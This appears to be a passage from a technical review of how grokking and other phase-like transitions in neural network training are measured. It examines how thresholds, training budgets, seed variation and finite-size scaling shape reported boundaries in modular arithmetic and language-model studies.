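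*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported sharp transitions but not all, because researchers have also seen them in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations. Which transitions in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism remains an open question. Zhao adds that the metric and a change of mechanism can both contribute to the same jump. A network may gradually learn several prerequisites and then combine them into a new circuit, while a pass/fail score reveals only the final step.

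Averaging over different kinds of question can also create a threshold. In one of Zhao's examples, performance on easy questions gets worse or levels off while performance on hard questions improves. Suppose a test is half easy and half hard. If accuracy on the easy questions falls from 80% to 60% while accuracy on the hard ones rises from 0% to 20%, overall accuracy stays at 40%. Once accuracy on the easy questions stops falling, overall accuracy starts to rise, and learning seems to have only just begun.

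A mechanism can also change without a jump in the metric. In the superposition example with two features and one dimension, the lowest loss changes slope but does not jump where a different arrangement becomes better.

### Four labels and two sets of criteria

Liu and colleagues used several cut-offs to sort the networks in their sweeps under four labels. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) kept the labels but changed the criteria.

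| Criterion | Liu and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the training data | training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | final training accuracy is at least 95% |
| Generalises | validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | final validation accuracy is at least 95% |
| Generalises promptly | fewer than 1,000 steps between the two crossings | validation accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95% |

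Both schemes label a network as confusion if it does not fit the training data, memorization if it fits but does not generalise, comprehension if it fits and generalises promptly, and grokking if it fits but generalises late.

Three invented runs show how much the choice matters. All of them end with 100% training accuracy.

| Run | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Label by the 2022 criteria | Label by the 2026 criteria |
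|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes 90% at step 400 and 95% at step 500 | 10% at step 500, passes 90% at step 1,200, ends at 100% | comprehension | grokking |
| B | passes 90% at step 2,000 and 95% at step 2,500 | 60% at step 2,500, passes 90% at step 9,000, ends at 98% | grokking | comprehension |
| C | passes 90% at step 1,000 and 95% at step 1,200 | 5% at step 1,200, passes 90% at step 30,000, ends at 93% | grokking | memorization |

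All three labels change, and A and B swap theirs. A generalises only 800 steps after fitting the training data, but it has learned almost nothing general when it fits. B has learned a good deal when it fits but takes another 6,500 steps to pass 90%. C misses the stricter cut-off by two percentage points. A more extreme run fits by step 1,000, stays near chance on the validation pairs until step 50,000 and ends at 100%. It counts as grokking under either set of criteria.

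The 2022 and 2026 schemes also give different labels to networks that generalise and later fail. The 2022 scheme records when a network first passes 90% accuracy, whereas the 2026 scheme uses the accuracies at the end of training. A network in Doshi and colleagues' forgetting phase generalises before strong weight decay makes it fail, so the 2022 scheme would class it as comprehension or grokking and the 2026 scheme as confusion.

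When the validation set is small, a single wrong answer can change a network's label. Liu and colleagues used ten validation pairs for addition, so a network must get all ten right to exceed 90% accuracy and be labelled comprehension rather than memorization. For a map of networks trained on handwritten digits, they lowered the cut-off for validation accuracy to 60%, so a network with 70% validation accuracy would count as generalizing on that map and as memorizing on the others.

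### Slowing down a single run

Fixed numbers of steps can even produce all four labels from a single learning curve. Suppose a run passes 90% on the training pairs at step 200 and on the validation pairs at step 800. If a lower learning rate merely slows everything down by the same factor, the 2022 criteria give these labels:

| Slowed down by | Training passes 90% | Validation passes 90% | Label |
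|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 200 | step 800 | comprehension |
| 10 | step 2,000 | step 8,000 | grokking |
| 200 | step 40,000 | step 160,000 | memorization |
| 1,000 | step 200,000 | step 800,000 | confusion |

The network goes through the same states in the same order every time. The labels change because the 1,000-step gap and the 100,000-step budget stay fixed while the run gets longer. Zhao's ratio of the two crossing times would be 4 in every row if the experimenter trained long enough to measure it. The 2026 criterion for prompt generalisation also avoids this problem because it compares the two accuracies at the same moment, but it still needs a long enough run.

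Slow learning cannot explain all of Liu and colleagues' map, because they found memorization where the decoder learns fast and has little weight decay, rather than where it learns slowly. But they also report that a very slow decoder combined with fast-learning input vectors takes a long time to generalize, which they attribute to the decoder's slow training. In that part of the map, "grokking" may mean little more than slow learning.

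### When the budget changes along the sweep

Tian and colleagues trained transformers to compute $x^y$ modulo 1997, with $x$ and $y$ below $n$. They mapped the four labels over learning rate and weight decay for several values of $n$ from 97 to 1997. As $n$ grew, memorization disappeared, comprehension appeared and confusion became common. They interpret this as a result of how the set of weights with low training loss and the set with low validation loss change as the dataset grows. Both sets, they argue, shrink and increasingly coincide, leaving fewer solutions that fit only the training data.

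But the length of training also changed with $n$. The networks trained for 150,000 epochs at $n=97$ and only 2,000 at $n=1997$. Larger datasets need more updates per epoch, but by Tian and colleagues' formula the total number of updates still fell from 150,000 to about 62,000, although they say that they increased it for harder tasks. Slow networks therefore had less time to fit the larger datasets, which could account for some of the increase in confusion. Shorter training can't easily explain the appearance of comprehension, because stopping a run early does not make it generalise sooner.

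Two shortcuts also make these maps look cleaner than independent runs would. For each dataset, every cell started from the same initial weights and used the same random seed, so the maps show no variation between seeds. When two consecutive values of weight decay led to confusion, Tian and colleagues also marked all higher values at that learning rate as confusion without training the networks. Part of the confusion region is therefore assumed, and any isolated successes there would be missed.

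Tian and colleagues also found that the same amount of data can produce different labels. They trained on half of all pairs for addition modulo 97. The network grokked with a random split, but when they always kept $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ on the same side of the split, validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. A map with the share of training pairs on its axis would put both results at the same point.

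The random and symmetric splits also differ in another control parameter, coverage, which is the share of unordered pairs with at least one order in the training set. Since $a+b=b+a$, either order reveals the answer to both. The random split covers about 75% of the unordered pairs, and the symmetric split covers 50%. When Tian and colleagues varied the size of the random split, complete grokking began between 64% and 70% coverage. When they varied how many mirrored pairs stayed together, it began between 65% and 68%. The two boundaries are therefore close together when measured by coverage.

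Even so, 65% is not a general minimum. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked after training on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, which covers only about 51% of the unordered pairs. The difference may be due to weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues used and Tian and colleagues did not. Training for longer might also move the boundary, as it did for networks held at a high weight norm.

The networks trained on the symmetric split also show why a performance label needs separate evidence about mechanism. Some Fourier frequencies were stronger than others, though less clearly than in networks that had grokked. Tian and colleagues conclude that the Fourier pattern is a misleading measure of progress. But the networks might contain a weak version of the circuit, hidden by the memorised answers. The label "memorization" can't rule this out, because it means only that validation accuracy is low. Restricted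 and excluded loss would test this better.

### A structural measure with its own cut-offs

Liu and colleagues' representation quality index (RQI), the share of possible parallelograms that a network's number vectors form, also depends on a threshold. If $E_i$ is the vector for the number $i$ and $i+j=m+n$, the four vectors count as a parallelogram when

$$|(E_i+E_j)-(E_m+E_n)|\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerance. Liu and colleagues used $\delta=0.01$ in one set of measurements.

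The numbers 0 to 3 give three combinations to check: 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. Suppose the network places the numbers on a line at 0, 1, 2 and $3+\varepsilon$. The first equation holds exactly, and the other two are off by $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks smoothly towards zero, the RQI stays at 1/3 until $\varepsilon$ reaches the threshold $\delta = 0.01$, then jumps to 1. If $\delta$ were 0.1, it would jump earlier. With so few combinations, the index can jump even though the vectors move smoothly.

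The size of the vectors matters too. Dividing them all by 10 also divides every mismatch by 10, so more combinations fall within a fixed tolerance even though the arrangement has not changed. Any sweep whose control parameter affects vector size carries this risk, unless the researchers first rescale the vectors to a common size.

Liu and colleagues applied a second cut-off when they recorded how many steps networks took to reach an RQI above 0.95. For addition of the numbers 0 to 9, they report a transition when the training set contains about 40% of the pairs. The cut-offs probably did not create this boundary. Each pair of training examples with the same sum imposes an equation on the vectors. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that these equations force the vectors into evenly spaced points on a line. This calculation does not use the 0.95 cut-off, and the probability also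 changes at around 40%.

Their theory also predicts what a different tolerance would do. In a simplified version of training, the slowest mismatch shrinks as $e^{-\lambda\eta t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ depends on the training pairs. If the mismatch starts at 1, it reaches the tolerance after

$$t=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda\eta}$$

steps. Tightening $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this time 1.5 times as long wherever $\lambda$ is positive. With too few training pairs, $\lambda$ is zero and the mismatch never shrinks, so no choice of tolerance would make the network reach the cut-off. A different $\delta$ would change the times but not the position of the boundary.

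A high RQI is evidence of the parallelogram structure, but a low one is harder to interpret. Vectors with many dimensions could form a perfect line in one dimension and be random in the rest. The RQI would then be near 0, but the decoder could still generalise well by ignoring the random dimensions. On a task with the six permutations of three objects, networks were more accurate than predicted from their parallelograms, and Liu and colleagues infer that the networks had some other way of generalising.

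### A boundary between trained and untrained language models

In November 2026, Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, mapped language models by the geometry of their internal representations. They fed 96 long documents to each model and, at every layer, calculated two numbers for each document:

$$u=\frac{|\Delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}C^2}},\qquad d_C=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}C^2}.$$

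Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the document's average representation and that of the other documents, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the representations within the document. A large $u$ means the document is easy to tell from the others. The second number, $d_C$, is a participation ratio like the one Guo and colleagues used, and it estimates how many directions the representations vary in.

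The comparison covered 8 trained models and 156 untrained runs, which had the same architectures but random weights in their main blocks. In the later half of their layers, the trained models lie close together on the map, typically within a factor of about 1.2 of their average position. Groups of untrained runs that share an initialisation method and scale, but differ in architecture, spread over factors of roughly 2 to 25. This large contrast does not depend on a cut-off.

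Song and colleagues use a threshold to define the phase boundary. For each position on the map, they took the 2,000 nearest measured points and calculated what share came from trained models, giving the two groups equal total weight. They call the region where this share exceeds one half the "working phase" and the rest the "drifting phase". They call the region where the share is between 0.16 and 0.84 a coexistence band.

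This procedure would produce a boundary between almost any two groups of networks that differ on average. No partly trained networks contributed to the boundary, so it cannot show whether the geometry changes abruptly or gradually as a model learns. Its position also depends on which untrained networks the researchers included. Some untrained networks with intermediate initial weights lie near the trained ones, and adding more of them would increase the share of untrained points there and shrink the working phase.

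The term "coexistence" also suggests more than the band shows. In physics, two phases coexist when one system contains both, such as ice floating in water. Here the band is only the range where the two groups of points overlap. Its edges, 0.16 and 0.84, are set by convention. They correspond to one standard deviation on either side of the mean of a normal distribution, not to any property of the networks. If the two groups were normally distributed with equal width, edges at 0.05 and 0.95 would make the band about 1.8 times as wide.

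Song and colleagues expect the band to narrow in deeper networks. Testing this would be useful, but the effect may be hard to see. They extrapolate that doubling the depth of an untrained network would typically move the band by a factor of only about 1.5 on the map.

To follow a single model through training, they measured 19 saved versions of Pythia-1.4B, an openly available language model. The share of its late-layer points in the working phase rose from almost zero at step 256 to a large majority at step 512, a jump they interpret as a phase transition. But there is no saved version between those two steps, so a gradual change over 256 steps would look the same. The share also depends on a threshold, so if most points cross the boundary at about the same time, it rises steeply even if the points move slowly.

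The inertia coefficient is better evidence because it does not depend on the boundary. It measures how much a model's movement on the map from one layer to the next continues its previous movement, and it also fell sharply between steps 256 and 512, from around 0.5 to near 0. A third measure, of whether nearby paths through the layers converge, changed without a jump.

About 89% of the late-layer points in the untrained version of Pythia (step 0) were in the working phase, so the majority rule would have given it the same label as the trained models. Song and colleagues made an exception and assigned it to the drifting phase because its representations were still moving steadily in one direction. They acknowledge that position alone does not determine the phase. Applying a criterion that combines position and movement to every version would be more consistent than making an exception for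 one.

The working phase is weak evidence about mechanism. Trained models in this phase have a similar geometry, but they could still use different algorithms for the same task.

### Checking whether a cut-off made the boundary

The simplest check is to plot the raw value for every run before applying any labels. For the four learning phases, the raw values are the two crossing times, with unfinished runs marked as "later than step 100,000" instead of "never". For Pythia, they are $u$ and $d_C$, plotted against training step alongside the share of points in the working phase. These plots also show whether a boundary separates two clusters of runs or cuts through a continuous spread (the next section covers how outcomes split across seeds).

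Varying the cut-off is just as easy, because it requires no new training. Suppose a score rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 0.9 as the control parameter goes from 0 to 1. Cut-offs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 then put the boundary at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If the score instead jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the parameter reaches 0.5, all three cut-offs put the boundary at 0.5. A steep but continuous change can also leave the boundary in place, and the grid spacing limits how well researchers can distinguish it from a jump.

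Varying the training budget takes more compute, but researchers can partly test its effect with existing runs by applying the criteria at earlier steps. If the boundary is still moving between half the budget and the full budget, its final position depends partly on when training stopped. Longer runs are most useful close to the boundary, where a few extra networks may show whether it continues to move.

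Comparing several measures also helps, but measures that are transformations of each other don't provide independent evidence. For example, exact match $q^{30}$ is a function of per-token accuracy $q$. Plotting both can show that a steep rise in $q^{30}$ is a gentle rise in $q$, in which case the metric created the jump. But if $q$ jumps from 0.80 to 0.98 with nothing in between, $q^{30}$ jumps as well, so the two jumps count as one piece of evidence.

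A second quantity independently supports a threshold only if researchers could not have calculated that quantity from the first. Gibson and colleagues' threshold at about 94 Markov chains has this support because it appears both in the networks' attention and in their loss on new chains.

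## Does the boundary stay sharp across repeated runs and larger systems?

Even with a well-chosen measure and a harmless cut-off, researchers don't know whether each network near a boundary uses one of two mechanisms or all of them lie somewhere in between. They can find out by training many seeds at the same setting and plotting every result instead of the average. To learn whether the boundary is a sharp transition or a crossover, they also have to repeat the sweep on larger systems.

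### The same average from different networks

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn English statements into questions. The training questions fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. The rules disagree on sentences such as "The dog that can't swim does bark", where only the second gives "Does the dog that can't swim bark?" On such test sentences, a network that follows the main-auxiliary rule scores 100% and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%.

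With 80 seeds per depth, the three-layer networks formed one cluster at around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 56 six-layer networks had scored 100% and the other 24 had scored 0%, their average would also have been 70%, with no network near it. A majority label would be "main-verb rule" for both depths, yet the three-layer networks apply neither rule consistently.

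The same group trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the accuracies fell into a high and a low cluster. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped, while the mean and the share of runs above 20% rose more gradually. So a researcher who trains only one network per size will often see a jump even though the average over 200 seeds rises gradually. The distribution itself changed suddenly once, when successful runs first appeared as the depth went from two layers to three. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task.

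Exact match can exaggerate such a split, so they also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously with the network's predictions. The scores still formed two clusters. They found similar clustering on multiple-choice exam questions, using a language model whose final attention layer and output layer they had reset to random values before further training. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some seeds scored near 0% because their models did not answer in the required format, and others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The distribution of loss on these questions also had more than one peak ($p<0.001$ in a test against the best-fitting single-peaked distribution), while that of the general training loss had only one. Even real clusters in performance need not correspond to different mechanisms. In the question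 task the two clusters correspond to two rules, whereas in the exam task they mostly separate models that learned the answer format from models that did not.

An average over runs can even fall while the successful runs improve. On a counting task, mean accuracy fell and then rose again as the models got wider, although the successful runs improved steadily. The dip occurred because runs became less likely to succeed.

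### Several solutions at one setting

The superposition autoencoder also ends up in distinct solutions. Neubauer and Assis retrained the version with six features and two hidden dimensions at ten sparsities, with 200 seeds each. They ran this setup from two starting points, randomly perturbed squares and the hexagon that is optimal for very sparse features, for 4,000 runs in total. The final losses clustered at separate levels. At a sparsity of 0.892, some low-loss networks had a pentagon and others a square. The loss varied more among networks with the same shape than between the two shapes, so a researcher could not have told the shapes apart by loss.

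The initial weights also affected the result. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the hexagon has the lowest loss, but networks that started from random squares rarely reached it. A few extra runs suggested that they would have reached it more often with a learning rate ten times higher. A map of the most common shape would therefore change with the initial weights and the learning rate, even though its axis shows only sparsity.

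Physicists call this kind of dependence on history hysteresis. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced it deliberately in a three-layer linear network with two features to learn. Networks with random initial weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. At the same weight penalty, a network that had first trained under a stronger penalty, and so had kept only one feature, went about 5,500 epochs before abruptly learning the other. When the researchers varied the learning rate, the logarithm of this waiting time was proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as expected if random noise in training has to push the network over a barrier.

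As a test, researchers can take trained networks from both sides of a boundary and continue training them all at the same setting. If the two groups stay different, the setting alone does not determine the mechanism. If they slowly converge, the mixture of outcomes was temporary, and its proportions depended on how long the networks had been trained.

### How reliable is one seed?

Near a boundary, runs with the same seed can end differently. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on modular arithmetic and counted a run as grokking if its best accuracy on held-out examples reached 70%. Most runs stayed near chance or became almost perfect. Changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and hence the rounding errors, switched the outcome of 49 out of 300 runs. Moving from a CPU to a GPU switched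 19 out of 100. Neither change detectably affected the overall share of runs that grokked.

A single pair of runs could wrongly suggest that GPUs prevent grokking, and Ootani briefly had such a result before running more seeds refuted it. Even five seeds are often too few. If 20% of networks at some setting use a second mechanism, a sample of five will include none of them about one time in three. In Kataria's sweep, the time to generalise typically varied by 8% across five seeds, but by 18% at a setting near the edge of the grokking region, where chance could decide whether a run generalised before training ended.

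### A worked example

Suppose every network ends with mechanism A or mechanism B. Let $x$ be the control parameter, $x_0$ the setting at which both are equally likely, and $N$ the system size. If each unit of size multiplies the odds of B by the same factor, $e^{c(x-x_0)}$, then the total odds are $e^{Nc(x-x_0)}$, and the chance of B is

$$P_B=\frac{1}{1+e^{-Nc(x-x_0)}}.$$

The average of any order parameter over many seeds follows this smooth curve. The majority label, in contrast, jumps from A to B exactly at $x_0$, whatever the size. $P_B$ is 10% where $Nc(x-x_0)=-\ln 9$ and 90% where it equals $\ln 9$, so the range between them has width

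$$\frac{2\ln 9}{Nc}\approx\frac{4.4}{Nc}.$$

The second sweep is a crossover in which all seeds agree, and each network's score is $1/(1+e^{-10(x-x_0)})$ at every size. With $c=1$, the two sweeps have identical averages at $N=10$.

| System size $N$ | Width when each network picks A or B | Width of the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 0.44 |

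A map of majority labels looks the same in all six cases. At $N=10$, only a histogram of scores across seeds can distinguish the two sweeps, because one has scores near 0 and 1 where the other has scores near 0.5. At larger sizes, the sweeps also differ in width.

A split between seeds and a shrinking width are different findings, and either can occur alone.

| | Width shrinks with size | Width stays the same |
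|---|---|---|
| Seeds split into two groups | first-order transition | two mechanisms, chosen partly by chance at any size |
| Seeds agree | continuous transition | ordinary crossover |

The 64 seeds that Gibson and colleagues trained at the threshold for induction heads belong in the upper row, since some developed an induction head and others memorised. But we can't tell which column they belong in from one system size. The same is true of a steep curve in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026). Verma trained several architectures on addition modulo 97, with ten seeds per weight decay. A plain four-layer network without attention grokked in none of the runs below a weight decay of 0.05, in three of ten at 0.05 and in all ten at 0.07. That range is narrow, but we would need to measure its width at other sizes to tell whether it shrinks toward zero as the system grows.

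### Finite-size scaling, step by step

The standard way to test in physics whether a boundary stays sharp in larger systems is finite-size scaling, which starts with choosing what to enlarge. For a magnet, the obvious choice is the number of spins, but Zhao notes that grokking experiments usually have no built-in large-size limit, so the experimenter has to pick one and justify it.

The next step is to plot the order parameter against the control parameter for each system size, without rescaling. At a sharp transition, the curves get steeper as the system grows. Steepening alone is weak evidence, since the curves can steepen up to some size and then stop.

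A more demanding test uses the Binder cumulant, which compares the fourth and second powers of the order parameter $m$:

$$U_4=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}.$$

The angle brackets denote averages over repeated measurements, which for networks are runs with different seeds. $U_4$ is $2/3$ if all seeds give the same non-zero value, and $0$ if the values follow a Gaussian centred on zero.

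Near a continuous transition at $f_c$, the values of $m$ at size $p$ typically equal $p^{-a}$ times a quantity whose distribution depends only on $(f-f_c)\,p^{b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Both $\langle m^4\rangle$ and $\langle m^2\rangle^2$ then contain the factor $p^{-4a}$, which cancels from their ratio in the cumulant $U_4$, so $U_4$ depends only on $(f-f_c)\,p^{b}$. At $f=f_c$ this expression is zero for every $p$, so $U_4$ has the same value at all sizes. The curves for different sizes therefore cross at $f_c$, and we can find the crossing without knowing $a$ or $b$.

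A crossover fails this test. *Information-Driven Phase Transition on Weighted Graphs with Spontaneous Dimensional Sensitivity* (2026) gives an example from a model on graphs with 144, 256 and 400 nodes. The crossings moved apart as the graphs grew, and the paper concludes that the apparent ordering exists only at finite size.

Researchers then measure fluctuations using the susceptibility, which is the variance of the order parameter multiplied by the system size. If the system consists of many independent parts, the variance of their average falls as one over the size, so the susceptibility stays constant. If all the parts switch together, the variance doesn't fall, so the susceptibility grows with size. As the system gets larger, the peak of the susceptibility normally keeps growing at a sharp transition but eventually levels off at a crossover.

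It makes sense to ask about the order of the transition only after that. At a first-order transition, the distribution of repeated measurements has two peaks, one for each phase. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) found the expected signs in a model of social contagion: two peaks, a susceptibility peak that grew roughly in proportion to the system size $N$, and a boundary that shifted in proportion to $1/N$. Two peaks at a single small size are not enough, because they may stay apart or merge into one broad peak as the system grows, as *Detecting Multiple Phase Transitions in Lattice Systems with Intrinsic Dimensions* (2026) points out.

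### Grokking with a growing modulus

Bi and colleagues carried out this whole procedure for modular addition, with the modulus $p$ as the system size and the share $f$ of pairs used for training as the control parameter. They call their order parameter the spectral head–tail contrast. If $q_j$ is the share of the variance in a network's activity on held-out pairs that lies along the $j$-th strongest direction,

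$$m=\log\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_5}{q_6+q_7+\dots+q_{128}}.$$

$m$ is 0.41 when the five strongest directions hold 60% of the variance and 2.9 when they hold 95%. For each run, Bi and colleagues averaged $m$ over the last 40 logged checkpoints.

A finer grid of runs near the boundary followed the broad sweep of 6,500 runs. It included larger primes and again used fifty seeds per condition.

| | Broad sweep | Finer sweep |
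|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training shares | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Common crossing of the cumulants | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Support for growth over levelling off (ΔAIC) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest cumulant, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The curves of $m$ became steeper as $p$ grew, and the cumulants crossed near a common training share, with no significant drift in either sweep. The two crossing estimates differ by 0.028, but this is less concerning because the broad sweep had no training shares between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50.

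To test for a crossover, Bi and colleagues fitted two curves to the peak fluctuations, a power law in $p$ and a curve that levels off. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the fit. If each prime contributes one point, a ΔAIC of 11.4 means the squared error of the levelling curve was about 2.4 times that of the power law, and a ΔAIC of 16.8 means it was about 16 times as large.

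The evidence conflicts on whether the transition is first-order. In the finer sweep, the two largest primes had negative cumulants, which can be a sign of a first-order transition, but the results from the fifty seeds formed one peak instead of two. Bi and colleagues leave the question open, which seems right. They also ran the broad sweep on subtraction and multiplication and again found clustered crossings and growing fluctuations. The rough boundaries were 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication, compared with 0.411 for addition by the same method. Apart from the roughly $2/p$ of pairs that contain a zero, multiplication modulo a prime $p$ is addition modulo $p-1$ with the numbers relabelled, so the gap between 0.411 and 0.431 is a fair indication of how uncertain these positions are.

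### How strong is the case against a crossover?

The large ΔAIC rejects only one form of crossover, a constant times $1-e^{-bp}$, which rises fastest at the start and can at most double when $p$ doubles. Bi and colleagues did not test an S-shaped crossover, which would start slowly, climb and level off beyond $p=397$. They acknowledge that their comparison covers only a simple alternative. The primes span less than a factor of eight, so a later plateau is hard to exclude.

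The definition of susceptibility matters too. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is 50 throughout, and not by the system size, so their susceptibility can grow only if the variance does. A magnet's magnetisation per spin has a maximum, which limits its variance, but a log-ratio has no maximum, so its variance can keep growing. If half the seeds score 1 and half score 3, the variance is 1. If the upper group moves to 5, the variance is 4, although the same share of networks has switched. Some of the growth with $p$ could therefore mean only that ordered networks score higher on larger tasks. Bi and colleagues argue that the choice of prefactor doesn't affect their verdict. That is true for a constant but not for a factor of $p$, because multiplying by $p$ turns a variance that levels off into a susceptibility that grows without limit.

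A subtler problem is that the cumulant depends on where the order parameter's zero is set. The contrast $m$ is zero when the five strongest directions hold half the variance and negative when they hold less, although Bi and colleagues call it positive. If the variance were spread evenly over all 128 directions, $m$ would be $\log(5/123)=-3.2$. Comparing the average variance per direction in the two groups would be just as reasonable, and would add 3.2 to every score.

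Suppose 45 seeds have $m=0$ and 5 have $m=2$. Then $\langle m^2\rangle=0.4$ and $\langle m^4\rangle=1.6$, so

$$U_4=1-\frac{1.6}{3\times0.4^2}=-2.3.$$

Adding 3.2 to every score changes $U_4$ to 0.61, which removes the sign of first-order behaviour even though the networks are the same. Adding a constant also spoils the cancellation that produces the crossings, unless the exponent $a$ is zero. Subtracting the average over seeds before computing the cumulant would remove the dependence on where the score's zero is set. In this example, it gives −1.7 for both the original and shifted scores. Bi and colleagues could recalculate the cumulant this way from their existing runs.

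An idealised Fourier circuit shows how arbitrary the zero of $m$ is. Each key frequency contributes two directions, a cosine and a sine. With three equally strong frequencies, the five strongest directions hold five-sixths of the variance and $m$ is 1.6. With five frequencies, the top five directions hold half the variance and $m$ is 0. With six, $m$ is −0.34. All three networks use the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus, so the meaning of $m$ may drift with system size.

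This also makes the choice of five directions important. Bi and colleagues report similar results with three directions but a weaker separation with ten, especially at large $p$. Ten would be the natural number for a circuit with five key frequencies, so one might have expected a clearer separation. The activity in their networks is probably less tidy than the idealised circuit, but the weaker result is still a reason to repeat the analysis with a measure of the frequencies themselves.

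Bi and colleagues trained a network of width 128 for 40,000 steps at every modulus. With batches of 512, that is about 18,000 passes through the training data at $p=53$ and $f=0.4$, but only about 325 at $p=397$ and the same $f$. A larger modulus therefore means both a bigger task and less training per example. Recomputing the crossings at step 20,000 from the existing logs would show whether the number of training steps affects the boundary for large primes.

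All fifty seeds at a given condition also share one data split. Comparing them shows how much the initial weights and the course of training matter, but an unusually helpful split would shift all fifty results together. In experiments with mirrored pairs, Tian and colleagues showed that the choice of split can determine whether a network groks.

The single peak among the seeds does not rule out a first-order transition either. One of the two checks for a double peak requires groups of similar size, so it would miss a 45-to-5 split. The range in which both phases occur could also fall between two grid points if it had narrowed to less than 0.01 at the largest primes.

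### Two phases inside one network

Comparing seeds may also miss the coexistence of two phases, because both can occur among the neurons of a single network. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a first-order transition of this kind.

The theory describes networks that train with added noise until they reach equilibrium, so training time is not a variable. The order parameter $\Phi$ measures how closely a single neuron's weights match a pattern in the target function. In the simpler of its two models, the probability of $\Phi$ is roughly proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $S$ is a smooth function. When $d$ is large, nearly all neurons have a $\Phi$ close to the value that minimizes $S$.

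The transition then unfolds as follows:

1. With strong noise or little data, the lowest point is at $\Phi=0$, and no neuron has specialised.
2. As the noise falls or the data increase, another low point at a non-zero $\Phi$ becomes equally deep. Some neurons move there.
3. These neurons reduce the network's remaining error, which makes it less worthwhile for the others to follow. The two low points therefore stay level over a range of settings, while the share of specialised neurons rises.
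4. Eventually the specialised state wins outright, and practically all neurons adopt it.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel compare the intermediate range to vapour in a shrinking container. The vapour condenses gradually, because each droplet that forms relieves the pressure.

They tested the theory by training 200 networks at each of several scales on a target with a linear and a cubic part. The smallest scale had a width of 700, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. At larger scales, the networks began to learn the cubic part more sharply at a noise variance of about 0.18, and the distribution of $\Phi$ across neurons came closer to the predicted one. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically with $p=401$. The mixed range extended from a noise variance of 0.227 down to 0.175, and the remaining error fell by about 30% across it. This calculation uses all $p^2$ pairs as training data,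 so it can't predict a boundary in the fraction of pairs used for training.

In the mixed range, a histogram of seeds can fail to show a first-order transition. If every network at some setting has 30% specialised neurons, a measure taken over the whole network gives nearly the same value for each seed. The seeds then form one peak and the average changes without a jump, even though the transition is first-order at the level of neurons. The single peak that Bi and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the theory of Rubin and colleagues. A histogram of individual neurons would be a better test, for instance of how strongly each one concentrates on a single frequency. Doshi and colleagues found two groups of neurons that differ in this way inside single networks, although they had trained those networks on partly corrupted labels.

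Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the order of the transition. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) finds a continuous transition in a solvable model that learns a local rule. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Zhang and colleagues looked for the barrier that a first-order transition implies, did not find it, and proposed that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass. These theories concern different models, so there may be no single order for the grokking transition.

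### Why enlarging different things gives different answers

The sweep by Bi and colleagues does not follow the limit in which Rubin and colleagues' theory becomes exact. In that limit, doubling $p$ requires making the network 16 times wider and dividing the noise variance by 4, so going from $p=53$ to $p=397$ would take a network about 3,100 times wider. Bi and colleagues did not widen their network, so their results neither confirm nor refute the theory.

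Even among studies that increase the modulus, results differ on how far the boundary moves. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) proves that around $M\log M$ randomly chosen pairs are enough to preserve the structured solutions for modulus $M$. The required share of all $M^2$ pairs is therefore proportional to $\log M/M$, which falls by a factor of five between $M=53$ and $M=397$. The paper's experiments on modular addition follow this prediction, but Bi and colleagues found that the share hardly changed.

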